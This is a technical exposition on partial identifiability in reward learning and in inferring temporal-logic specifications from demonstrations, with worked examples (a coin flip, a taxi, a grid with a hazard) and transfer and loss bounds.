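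*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out the ambiguity of reward functions for many kinds of data. It treats a data source as a function f that maps each reward function to the data that would result from unlimited observation, such as a policy or a probability distribution over runs. Reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and the division of all reward functions into these groups is called the invariance partition of f. With enough data, a learner can find the group that contains the true reward function, but it cannot narrow the choice within that group.

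A data source f is no more ambiguous than a data source g if any two reward functions that give the same data under f also give the same data under g. This holds whenever one can compute g's data from f's. One can also let g be a use of the learned reward, such as computing an optimal policy, to check whether f's ambiguity matters for that use.

Environment-relative equivalence is also an invariance partition. Its data source maps a formula φ to L(φ) ∩ L(E), the set of feasible traces that a teacher would accept. Policy-equivalence is the partition induced by the function that maps a specification to the demonstrator's observable policy.

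### Changes to a reward function that data can hide

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that turn one member into another. A world with two states, A and B, illustrates all of these changes. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "jump" leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each. The agent starts in A, has a discount factor γ of 1/2, and gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in B. Its best policy is to jump until it reaches B and then stay.

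| Transition | Original | Shaped | Scaled | Redistributed | Same optimal actions | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| A, jump, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, jump, B | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, stay, B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, jump, A | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, jump, B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, stay, B (impossible) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

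Potential shaping uses a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The table uses Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2. The agent now gets 2 for entering B, 0 for staying there, and −2 for leaving. If it enters B and stays forever, it gets 2 at once instead of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which also adds up to 2. Over an infinite run, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the start state, so shaping changes the return (the total discounted reward) of every run from s₀ by the same amount.

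Positive scaling sets R₂ = c · R₁ for some c > 0. The table uses c = 10.

S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the random next state, is any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)].

In the table, a jump from A used to give a reward of 1 if it landed in B and now gives a reward of 1 if it lands in A. The average reward for the jump is 1/2 in both cases.

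An optimality-preserving transformation can change rewards in any way that leaves the same actions optimal in each state. Formally, there must be a function Ψ such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for all s and a, with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. Ψ(s) is then the best expected return from s under R₂. A fine of 100 for staying in A makes a bad action worse, so it meets the condition with Ψ(A) = 4/3 and Ψ(B) = 2.

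A mask of a set of transitions lets their rewards vary freely and fixes all other rewards. The agent can't get from A to B by staying, so the reward for that transition can be a million without any effect. Masks can also cover transitions that are possible but unreachable. If jumping stopped working in A, the agent would never get to B, and all rewards for actions in B would be irrelevant to its runs.

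### What each kind of data determines

Suppose the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, which means it takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. In the two-state world, Q is 4/3 for jumping from A and 2/3 for staying there. With β = 1, the demonstrator jumps from A 66% of the time. If all rewards are ten times as large, it does so 99.9% of the time, so an observer can infer the scale of the rewards from its behaviour.

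The demonstrator's behaviour doesn't reveal S′-redistribution, because Q depends only on expected rewards. It doesn't reveal shaping either, because shaping lowers Q by Φ(s) for every action in s, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged. In state B, for example, Q falls from 2 to 0 for staying and from 4/3 to −2/3 for jumping, so the gap between the actions is still 2/3. Skalse and colleagues prove that these two changes, and combinations of them, are the only ones that leave the policy unchanged. The same is true for a demonstrator that maximises reward plus entropy, like the patrolling agent of Shehab and colleagues. Recorded runs also don't show what the demonstrator would do in states it cannot reach.

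| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes that remain hidden | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising demonstrator | S′-redistribution, potential shaping, masks of unreachable transitions | 3.4 |
| Runs of an optimal demonstrator that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in the states it visits | 3.6 |
| The exact return of every possible run from the start | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, masks of unreachable transitions | 3.7 |
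| Noisy comparisons between such runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every start state, masks of unreachable transitions | 3.9 |

Optimal demonstrators leave the reward function most ambiguous, but they still constrain rewards in unvisited states. Suppose the agent starts in B and stays there, never visiting A. Raising the reward for staying in A from 0 to 10 per step would make A worth 20. Jumping from B would then be worth 6 and staying only 2, so the agent would jump. To keep the observed behaviour optimal, the transition from B to A would need a penalty, and 20 would be enough.

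In the noisy comparisons of Theorem 3.9, a person sees two runs and prefers run 2 to run 1 with probability

exp(β · G₂) / (exp(β · G₁) + exp(β · G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns. Adding a constant to both returns changes nothing. Multiplying them does make a difference. With β = 1, the person picks the better run 73% of the time if the returns differ by 1, and almost always if they differ by 10. A person who never made mistakes would give the same answers in both cases. Noisy comparisons therefore contain more information about rewards than perfect ones, provided that the noise has exactly this form and the learner sees each comparison many times.

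Theorem 3.8 covers comparisons between fragments of runs, which can begin in any state and have any length. These comparisons determine every reward except those of impossible transitions, because a person can compare a single transition with an empty fragment. Judging fragments would also help distinguish formulas. For example, a taxi run that began after the delivery would produce the trace {g}, which satisfies F g and violates F(p ∧ F g). A teacher who judged this fragment as if it were a complete run would distinguish the two formulas, which no run from the real start can do.

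Results also depend on which variables the reward can take as input. If the reward depends only on the state and action, S′-redistribution disappears, because the reward does not vary with the next state. For this usual textbook setting, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a state-dependent potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identifiability results from finite to continuous states and actions. It also shows that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. This error excludes directions that the demonstrations cannot identify, so more data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity.

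### The counterparts for formulas

Let v(τ) and w(τ) be the verdicts of φ and ψ on a trace τ, each either 1 or 0. We can treat a verdict as the return of the whole run. A mask of unreachable transitions then corresponds to a change in the verdicts on infeasible traces. A teacher who labels runs supplies the same kind of data as in Theorem 3.7, and the labels determine the formula up to environment-relative equivalence.

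Scaling and shaping have no real counterpart. From a single start state, their combined effect on returns would be

w(τ) = c · v(τ) + k

for every feasible trace, with c > 0. If φ is true of some feasible traces and false of others, then k and c + k must both be 0 or 1. Since c is positive, k = 0 and c = 1, and the formulas agree on every feasible trace. If φ has the same verdict on all feasible traces, ψ must also have a constant verdict, but it can be the opposite one. This is the exception found earlier for noisy demonstrators, who behave alike when success is certain and when it is impossible. Allowing c = −1 and k = 1 would bring back the ambiguity between φ and ¬φ.

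Shaping also changes when rewards arrive, which a formula does not specify. Suppose one reward machine gives the reward for a delivery at the pickup and another gives it at the drop-off. If both give every complete run the same total, they would be the same task when written as formulas.

Comparisons therefore work differently for formulas. If a person compares runs without mistakes and can report ties, their answers reveal which feasible traces are acceptable, provided they prefer at least one run to another. Noise in the answers adds no information because a formula, unlike a reward function, has no scale to discover.

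The freedom in Theorem 3.6 corresponds to feasible traces that an optimal demonstrator never produces, such as those that cross the hazard in the nine-square grid. As with rewards, this freedom is limited, because the demonstrator would have chosen any acceptable run with a lower cost.

The last two rows of the table below use a world with a coin, where h means heads and t means tails.

| Change to a reward function | Counterpart for formulas | Example |
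|---|---|---|
| Mask of impossible or unreachable transitions | Different verdicts on infeasible traces | F g and F(p ∧ F g) in the taxi world |
| Different rewards in states that an optimal demonstrator could reach but does not visit | Different verdicts on feasible traces that the demonstrator never produces | F g and F g ∧ G ¬n in the nine-square grid |
| Positive scaling | None | |
| Potential shaping | None, except that certain success and certain failure look alike | "true" and F g in the grid, with runs of one move |
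| S′-redistribution | Exchanged verdicts on equally likely outcomes of an action | F h and F t with a fair coin |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | Different chances of success, but the same best actions | F h and F(h ∨ t) |

### The coin example

A demonstrator can flip a fair coin or do nothing, and the run then ends. The feasible traces are {} {h}, {} {t} and {} {}. Whether the task is F h ("eventually heads") or F t ("eventually tails"), flipping succeeds half the time and doing nothing always fails, so an optimal demonstrator flips the coin in both cases.

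A noisy demonstrator does not always flip. In the causal model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, if success has value θ = 2, flipping has value θ/2 = 1 and doing nothing has value 0. The demonstrator therefore flips with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, whether the formula is F h or F t. The learner sees heads in 37% of runs, tails in 37% and no flip in 27%, after rounding. Every feasible trace occurs, and the formulas disagree on two of the three, but the learner cannot tell even from unlimited demonstrations which formula the demonstrator has in mind. F h and F t are policy-equivalent here, although they are not equivalent relative to the environment.

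As a reward function, F h gives 1 if the flip lands on heads, and F t gives 1 if it lands on tails. Swapping these two rewards is an S′-redistribution. This kind of ambiguity requires actions with random outcomes, because when every action has a definite outcome, S′-redistribution can change only the rewards of impossible transitions. It therefore did not arise for the noisy demonstrator in the nine-square grid.

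If the learner knew that every recorded run was a success, it could tell F h from F t, because a single run with tails would refute F h. But the runs are unlabelled, and half of the flips are failures.

A biased coin can also make the formulas distinguishable if the demonstrator is noisy. If the coin lands on heads 70% of the time, the noisy demonstrator flips in 80% of runs under F h and 65% under F t, so about a hundred runs would usually show the difference. With a 51% chance of heads, the rates are 73.5% and 72.7%, and it would take tens of thousands of runs. An optimal demonstrator always flips, however biased the coin is, as long as both sides are possible. Its behaviour doesn't even distinguish F h from F(h ∨ t), which any flip satisfies. A noisy demonstrator's behaviour would distinguish those two even with a fair coin, since it would flip 88% of the time for F(h ∨ t).

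Reward functions remain ambiguous however the coin is biased. If heads has a 70% chance, a reward of 1 for heads has an expected value of 0.7, and so does a reward of 7/3 for tails. Formulas can't be scaled this way because each outcome either satisfies a formula (1) or doesn't (0). A formula satisfied by one outcome has the same expected value as a formula satisfied by another only if the two outcomes are equally likely, so this ambiguity is rarer for formulas than for reward functions.

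Longer runs may also help tell formulas apart. Suppose the demonstrator can act twice and the first flip lands on heads. Under F h the task is complete, so the noisy demonstrator flips again half the time. Under F t the demonstrator still needs tails, so it flips again 73% of the time. But if the task concerns only the first flip, with X h and X t as the candidates, nothing the demonstrator does later affects its success. It then acts at random after either result, so X h and X t remain indistinguishable in runs of any length.

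### Transitions, histories and one-sided evidence

A mask applies to single transitions, whereas a formula is evaluated on a whole history. In a row of three squares labelled {}, {} and {g}, an agent that starts on the first square and moves at most one square at a time cannot reach the goal before the third step of the trace. F g is therefore equivalent there to X X F g, which requires g at the third step or later. The trace {} {g} satisfies F g but not X X F g. That trace is infeasible in this environment, but the change from {} to {g} occurs in every successful run. Masking label changes that never occur would therefore miss this ambiguity.

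Adding memory makes the comparison work for any two given formulas. If their automata run alongside the environment, two formulas that are equivalent relative to that environment disagree only in unreachable states of the combined system, as with a mask. But each pair of formulas needs its own memory, while Skalse and colleagues fix one set of states in advance and consider all reward functions on it. They expect history-dependent rewards to bring new kinds of hidden change, and leave most of this to later work.

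A mask also lets each reward vary independently of the others, whereas the verdicts on infeasible traces can vary only as far as the candidate formulas allow. The finite set of formulas that Roy and Huang search, for example, cannot cover every possible assignment of verdicts to infinitely many infeasible traces. The groups in such a set may therefore be much smaller than the comparison with masks suggests.

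Successful runs do not fit this framework, because the formulas consistent with them do not form an equivalence class. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem when an optimal demonstrator need not use every optimal action. An agent that always jumps from A might prefer jumping or might be indifferent and happen to jump. A reward of zero everywhere can explain any behaviour, but other rewards cannot explain everything an indifferent agent might do. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the demonstrator takes all optimal actions with positive probability. Amin and Singh instead accept any answer from the learner if the true reward is constant.

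### The assumed demonstrator

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a task into behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what happens if this assumption is wrong. Their learner finds a reward function that would explain the observed policy if its model of the demonstrator were correct. They determine which other kinds of demonstrator would still lead the learner to an acceptable reward function in the same environment.

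A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still gets the optimal policies right if the real demonstrator gives every action a positive probability and the best actions the highest. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β. Similarly, a learner that assumes entropy maximisation can be wrong only about the weight on entropy if it has to rank all policies correctly. The optimality model tolerates no error. The two noisy models leave the same ambiguity in the reward function, but they are not interchangeable. An entropy-maximising demonstrator may prefer a slightly worse action that leaves it more options later, and a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would mistake that action for the best one.

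An error about θ is harmless when inferring a reward because it only changes the reward's scale, but it can change the meaning of an inferred formula, which has no scale to adjust. Suppose a coin lands on heads 70% of the time, and a demonstrator with θ = 2 and the task F h flips it in 80% of runs. A learner that believes θ is 14/3 expects a flip in 96% of runs under F h and 80% under F t, so it chooses F t. With the same wrong θ, a learner inferring a reward could explain the behaviour with a reward of 3/7 for heads, which still favours heads.

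Errors about the environment can be serious when learning either reward functions or temporal specifications. Skalse and Abate prove that if S′-redistribution of the reward leaves a model's predicted behaviour unchanged, a learner that uses the model with the wrong transition probabilities can end up with the wrong optimal policies. In the coin world, a learner that believed the coin favoured tails by 70% to 30% would also attribute the 80% flipping rate to F t, even if it knew θ exactly.

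How the demonstrator discounts future rewards also matters. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents that may use hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. In its example, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the later benefit has a reward of 30. Before buying, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once it has the membership, it values the rest of the plan at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

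An agent may stick to its original plan, follow its current preference without foreseeing the reversal, or foresee the reversal and never buy the membership. Skalse and Abate show that for noisy versions of the last two, which don't commit to a plan, a form of potential shaping still leaves behaviour unchanged. It again shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, but those values now depend on how the agent discounts and whether it foresees its own reversals. Two reward functions can therefore produce the same behaviour in one kind of agent and different behaviour in another.

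These reversals can occur only when rewards arrive at different times, as they can with a reward machine. If all runs have the same length and the only reward is given at the end for satisfying the formula, discounting affects every plan equally and cannot change which is best. For a noisy demonstrator, it changes only how strongly the chance of success influences each action. If the learner ignores this change, the effect is like that of an error in θ.

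## When is the ambiguity harmless?

People infer a formula to use it, and they may not need to know exactly which formula the teacher meant. Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every specification that fits the data gives the same result.

### Planning, monitoring and explaining

A planner looks for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying a formula. If two formulas are equivalent relative to the environment, as in the taxi world, every policy has the same probability of satisfying each, so the planner can use either. The ambiguity can also be harmless when the formulas disagree on feasible traces. With the fair coin, every policy has the same probability of satisfying F h as F t, so a planner that uses the wrong formula still finds an optimal policy for the right one.

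Some planning problems require knowing more than which policy is best. The best policy under both F h and F(h ∨ t) is to flip, but the flip succeeds half the time under the first and always under the second. If success earns a reward of 10 and a flip carries a penalty of 7, flipping is worthwhile only under the second formula. Skalse and colleagues also point out that learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate show that noisy demonstrators reveal this ranking when the task is specified by a reward function and the environment stays the same. Optimal demonstrators reveal the best policies but generally not how the others compare.

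Even error-free comparisons between runs can leave rewards too ambiguous for planning. Suppose three runs have returns of 0, 1 and 3, or of 0, 2 and 3. A person would rank them the same way in both cases. But an even gamble between the first and third runs has an expected return of 1.5, which is better than the second run if its return is 1 and worse if it is 2. Formulas avoid this problem because a run either satisfies them or doesn't.

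A monitor reads the trace of a run and reports whether it satisfies the formula. F h and F t are no longer interchangeable for this purpose, because every flip satisfies one and violates the other. Formulas that are equivalent relative to the environment remain interchangeable as long as the recorded trace is feasible. If a faulty sensor misses the pickup, the taxi's recording might be the infeasible trace {} {} {g}, which satisfies F g but violates F(p ∧ F g).

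The ambiguity can matter for monitors that report before the end of a run. Once the taxi has delivered the passenger, F g is satisfied whatever happens next. G F g is equivalent to F g in the taxi world, but a later step without g would violate it. A monitor that checks every conceivable continuation would therefore report success at once for F g but give no verdict yet for G F g. A monitor that checks only feasible continuations would give the same verdict for both.

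Ambiguity is least acceptable when the specification is used to explain the task to a person. Skalse and Abate note that inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's true intentions if the aim is imitation, but that the match is crucial if the aim is to understand the demonstrator. In DoorKey, F k and ¬o U k are equivalent, but a person could learn only from the second that breaking the door down before getting the key is wrong.

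An explanation therefore requires the correct L(φ), including the infeasible traces. A monitor needs only L(φ) ∩ L(E), and a planner needs only the probability with which each policy satisfies φ. In a given environment, L(φ) determines L(φ) ∩ L(E), which in turn determines these probabilities. So any ambiguity that is harmless for explaining is harmless for monitoring, and any that is harmless for monitoring is harmless for planning. The key and coin examples show that the reverse is false.

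### Environments that allow nothing new

Now suppose the formula will be used in a deployment environment E′ instead of the original environment E. Trace inclusion means that L(E′) ⊆ L(E), so every trace that is feasible in E′ was already feasible in E. If φ and ψ are equivalent relative to E, trace inclusion guarantees that they are also equivalent relative to E′:

L(E′) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) ⊆ L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅.

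Every run in E′ produces a trace in L(E′), and the two formulas agree on all of these traces. Any policy in E′ therefore satisfies φ and ψ with the same probability, even if it has memory or chooses actions randomly. The ranking of policies, including which are best, is the same under both formulas.

If trace inclusion fails, some trace u is feasible in E′ but not in E, and some formulas that are equivalent relative to E are not equivalent relative to E′. An LTLf formula χ can describe u exactly by listing what is true at each step and stating that no further step follows. If a formula φ rejects u, then φ ∨ χ differs from φ only on u. If φ accepts u, then φ ∧ ¬χ differs from φ only on u. In both cases, the two formulas are equivalent relative to E but not to E′. A particular pair may still be equivalent relative to both, and a product search in E′ can check this.

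| Change to the environment | Does it allow new traces? |
|---|---|
| Removing an action | No |
| Changing the probabilities of outcomes that were already possible | No |
| Making a square slippery, if the agent could already move to where it slips | No |
| Adding a wall | Not if the agent could already wait next to it |
| Starting in a different state | Often |
| Adding an action | Often |

Walls need the extra condition because a wall can make new traces feasible if an agent that walks into it stays in place. In the nine-square grid, the hazard is in the middle, so every move takes the agent off it. If someone builds a wall along one side of the hazard, an agent that walks into the wall stays on the hazard for a second step. The trace {} {} {n} {n} then becomes feasible, and F(n ∧ X n), which used to be equivalent to false, becomes satisfiable. If the wall removes the move instead, no new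 traces become feasible.

A new start state can matter even if the agent could already reach it, because the trace no longer contains the steps that led there. In the Office world, f U g is equivalent to false because the agent starts in an unlabelled cell. If it started in the office, the first step would satisfy the formula. New actions can matter too. If the agent in DoorKey could drop the key, it might do so after opening the door, and G(o → k) would no longer be true of every run.

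If every trace of a new environment is also feasible in E, the ambiguity is guaranteed to remain harmless only for formulas that agree on every feasible trace of E. Formulas that merely lead to the same policy in E can lead to different policies in the new environment. For example, blocking the corridor in the nine-square grid adds no new traces, but a demonstrator then acts differently under F g ∧ G ¬n than under F g.

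### Checking trace inclusion one step at a time

L(E′) is usually infinite, so one can't compare the traces one by one. A simulation relation reduces the problem to single steps. It pairs states of E′ with states of E such that:

- the two start states form a pair,
- the states in each pair have the same label, and
- whenever s′ and s form a pair and some action can lead from s′ to t′, some action can lead from s to a state t that forms a pair with t′.

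If such a relation exists, trace inclusion follows by induction. The first two conditions let E match the first step of any run in E′, and the third lets it match each later step. The actions need not have the same names or probabilities.

For example, let E be a row of three squares labelled {}, {} and {g}, where the agent can stay put or move one square. Let E′ be a row of four squares with g on the last. We can pair the first squares with each other, both middle squares of E′ with the middle square of E, and the goals with each other. When the agent in E′ moves between its two middle squares, the agent in E stays where it is. Every other move can be matched directly, so F g and X X F g, which are equivalent in E, are also equivalent in E′. They would not be equivalent in a row of two squares, because {} {g} would become feasible.

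To find a simulation relation, a program can start with all pairs of states that have the same label and repeatedly delete pairs that fail the third condition. When no more pairs fail, a simulation exists exactly when the pair of start states remains. The program considers at most |S′| · |S| pairs, where S′ and S are the two sets of states.

Trace inclusion can hold even when no simulation exists. Suppose that in E′ a hallway leads from room A to both B and C, while in E there are two hallways from A, one leading only to B and the other only to C. The traces are the same, but neither hallway of E can match both moves from the hallway of E′. An exact test has to work with sets of states of E, as in the proof by Xu and colleagues, and there may be as many as 2^|S| of these sets.

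### How much can the wrong formula cost?

If two formulas do disagree on feasible traces, the choice between them may still make little difference. Let P_φ(π) be the probability that policy π satisfies φ in the deployment environment, and let d(π) be the probability that π produces a trace in the disagreement set. Suppose φ is the intended formula, but the planner uses ψ. Let π_φ and π_ψ be the best policies for each. The loss is

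P_φ(π_φ) − P_φ(π_ψ) = [P_φ(π_φ) − P_ψ(π_φ)] + [P_ψ(π_φ) − P_ψ(π_ψ)] + [P_ψ(π_ψ) − P_φ(π_ψ)].

The first bracket is at most d(π_φ), because only traces in the disagreement set can satisfy one formula and not the other. The third is at most d(π_ψ) for the same reason. The second is never positive, because π_ψ is the best policy for ψ. Therefore

loss ≤ d(π_φ) + d(π_ψ).

Suppose a robot should reach g without touching a hazard, but the planner has learned only F g. A direct route across the hazard reaches g 98% of the time, and a detour around it reaches g 95% of the time. The best policy for the intended formula takes the detour and never produces a trace in the disagreement set, so d(π_φ) = 0. The best policy for F g takes the direct route, so d(π_ψ) = 0.98. The bound is therefore 98 percentage points, and the actual loss is 95, because the direct route never satisfies the intended formula.

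Now suppose the direct route touches the hazard in only 1% of runs, all of which reach the goal. The route satisfies the intended formula 97% of the time, so it is the best policy for both formulas. The bound on the loss is 2 percentage points, but the actual loss is zero.

Both probabilities in the bound are for optimised policies. If the demonstrator is optimal for φ in the deployment environment, its runs give an estimate of d(π_φ) but not of d(π_ψ). In the first version of the example, the demonstrator always takes the detour, so the two formulas agree on every demonstration, but the planner still fails every time.

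Random runs are no better. If the direct route takes five moves and each move has four options, a random agent follows it about once in 1,024 attempts. The formulas would disagree on roughly 0.1% of random five-move runs, but the planner would take that route every time. In general, an optimised policy can make a trace of n moves up to |A|ⁿ times as likely as a random agent does, where |A| is the number of actions. The wrong hypotheses that Roy and Huang's random tests missed disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of runs. With the taxi's six actions, the resulting limit on d(π) exceeds 100% for runs of four moves, so it guarantees nothing.

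### Coverage conditions for rewards

Bounds on the loss from optimising the wrong reward function have a similar form. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) bounds this loss by a distance between the two reward functions, measured over a chosen distribution of transitions called the coverage distribution. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proves a similar bound for a related distance. The bound assumes that, for some number K, neither reward function's optimal policy makes a transition at any time step with more than K times its probability under the coverage distribution. The bound grows in proportion to K. If a transition makes up 0.1% of the coverage distribution and one of the optimal policies is certain to make it at a particular time step, K must be at least 1,000. If the coverage distribution leaves that transition out, no K satisfies the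 assumption.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that infers a reward from an expert in a source environment and uses it in a target environment with different transition probabilities. The learner also has recorded transitions from the target, and the paper's guarantees require these to cover the states and actions that the best target policy visits. For the main method, which solves the equations for both environments together, the source data must also cover those states and actions. The simpler method, which learns the reward first and then plans with it, needs source data that cover everything in the target data. Demonstrations therefore have to include situations that matter in the target, even if they are unimportant in the source.

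Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 actions. They changed the clinical transition probabilities but did not test changes that make new outcomes possible. With 2,500 source episodes, solving the equations together cut the squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so large errors in the values did little harm to the policy.

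Good coverage does not determine which reward is right. Many rewards explain the same expert's behavior, so Hao and colleagues select one by fixing the reward of an anchor, which in the sepsis test is the action of giving no treatment. Their bounds limit the error in estimating the selected reward but can't show that it is the correct one.

Rewards inferred from behaviour can also fail to transfer when the new environment makes nothing possible that was impossible in the old one. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid where an agent that tries to move right lands to the right, above right or below right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these three outcomes, and another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse the signs for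 outcomes to the left and give 0 for landing directly above or below, they give every action the same expected reward, so no demonstrator's policy can distinguish them.

If the grid stops being slippery, no new moves become possible, but the first reward function now favours going right and the second favours going left. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity rules out any guarantee of transfer whenever the transition probabilities change, even in a single state. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect through potential shaping, except in environments where actions make no difference.

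The contrast with formulas comes mainly from the data. Environment-relative equivalence requires agreement on every feasible run, whereas a demonstrator's policy reveals only averages over outcomes. Formulas inferred from behaviour have the same weakness, because F h and F t are policy-equivalent with a fair coin but not with a biased one. Conversely, a learner given the exact return of every possible run in the slippery grid could predict all returns in the non-slippery grid.

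Transfer is easier if the reward depends only on the state and action, which rules out S′-redistribution. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies this case for demonstrators who randomise their actions, for example to maximise reward plus entropy. It calls a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each environment, the optimal policy for that reward loses at most ε under the true reward. The learner still cannot detect potential shaping, but which reward changes count as shaping depends on the transition probabilities. These changes form a subspace for each environment, and the paper uses the angles between two environments' subspaces to measure how much they differ.

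If all the angles are small, a reward learned from one expert also works reasonably well in the other environment, with an error bound that grows with the largest angle. To learn a reward that works in every environment, the learner needs at least two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments. Their demonstrations then determine the reward up to an added constant, which is harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on these results and also links similar environments to local transfer and diverse ones to broad transfer.

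An example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows why it matters that the environments are sufficiently different. The true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In the first environment the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, and in the second they have only a slight effect. The experts in both environments are therefore nearly optimal for the negative of the true reward. Perfect knowledge of their policies would rule that reward out, but finite data may not. In a third environment, where the agent can leave the rewarding state, an agent with the negated reward prefers to do so.

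### Is the simpler formula good enough?

If two formulas are equivalent in the environment where people will use them, there is a practical case for choosing the simpler one. F g is easier to read than F(p ∧ F g), and its automaton is smaller, so a planner in the 101-state taxi world considers at most 202 combinations of states instead of 303.

Engineers who verify software already make such replacements deliberately. Duret-Lutz, Poitrenaud and Thierry-Mieg (2025), in *Simplifying LTL Model Checking Given Prior Knowledge*, start with a system, a property to check and a formula K that the system is known to satisfy. A program checks the property by searching for a run of the system that violates it, using an automaton that accepts all violations. Every run of the system satisfies K, so the automaton can accept or reject runs that violate K without changing the result. Duret-Lutz and colleagues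 use this freedom to simplify the automaton.

In one example with infinite runs, a violation is any run that satisfies F(a ∧ c) ∨ G(F b ∧ F ¬b). Under K, c is always true and b is true forever from some point on. This makes the second half of the formula impossible and c redundant in the first half, so the program only has to look for runs that satisfy F a. On a benchmark of 97,950 problems, simple facts about each system were enough to settle about half without running a model checker. The benchmark's formulas were randomly generated, so the share could be different for rules that engineers write.

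However, the replacement is valid only as long as the environment satisfies K. F a contains neither b nor c, so someone who sees only the simplified formula can't tell that its validity as a replacement depends on them. Similarly, F g in the taxi world doesn't show that a delivery requires a pickup. An engineer who changes how deliveries work would need to know that someone relied on this fact to shorten the formula. If the formula was inferred, possibly nobody knows, because a learner biased toward short formulas may have returned F g without reporting the alternative.

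## When does a change of environment or behaviour make the ambiguity matter?

In the taxi world, F g can replace F(p ∧ F g) only while a delivery requires a pickup. If that stops being true, the two formulas reward different behaviour, and a planner will follow whichever one it has. Formulas that led to the same behaviour for other reasons, such as a convenient route or a fair coin, can start to lead to different behaviour even if no new trace becomes possible.

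### New traces

If a taxi company updates its software so that a trip counts as delivered when the driver selects "drop off" at the destination, with or without a passenger on board, the trace {} … {} {g} becomes feasible. This trace satisfies F g but violates F(p ∧ F g).

Suppose the taxi starts two moves from the destination, and the passenger waits five moves away in the opposite direction. The last column of the table assumes that each action has a 1% chance of ending in a breakdown.

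| Plan | Actions | F g | F(p ∧ F g) | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the passenger, then deliver | 14 | satisfied | satisfied | 87% |
| Drive to the destination empty | 3 | satisfied | violated | 97% |

A planner that is given F g and minimises time will choose the empty trip, and so will one that ignores time and maximises the chance of satisfying F g. If breakdowns never happened, both trips would score equally for the second planner, and its tie-breaking rule would decide whether the passenger got a ride.

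A teacher who wanted the pickup could easily end up with such a planner. Roy and Huang's learner tries smaller formulas first, and no label in the original taxi world can rule out F g. So under the exhaustive rule, it returns F g even if the target is F(p ∧ F g), and this counts as a success in their test.

The longer formula, F(p ∧ F g), is not always the safer choice. If passengers could walk to the destination, a teacher who only cared about their arrival would accept the trace {} {g}. A taxi with the longer formula would count the same trace as a failure, and it could no longer complete its task because a passenger who has arrived never gets back into the taxi.

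A new trace distinguishes two formulas only if one holds on it and the other does not. After the software update, g still stays true once it becomes true, so F g and G F g remain equivalent.

### Lost routes

In the nine-square grid, the corridor is the shortest way to the goal, and it happens to avoid the hazard. Suppose an obstruction blocks every move into the corridor square.

| Route | Moves | F g | F g ∧ G ¬n | Available afterwards? |
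|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the corridor | 2 | satisfied | satisfied | No |
| Across the hazard | 4 | satisfied | violated | Yes |
| Around the bottom of the grid | 6 | satisfied | satisfied | Yes |

Before the obstruction, a planner that minimised moves took the corridor under either formula. Afterwards, it crosses the hazard if given F g and goes around if given F g ∧ G ¬n. If F g ∧ G ¬n is the intended formula, planning with F g caused no failures before the obstruction but now fails on every run.

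No new trace has become feasible, but the two formulas already disagreed on {} {} {n} {} {g}, so the guarantee from trace inclusion never applied to them. A monitor that flags traces that were impossible in the original grid would also raise no alarm.

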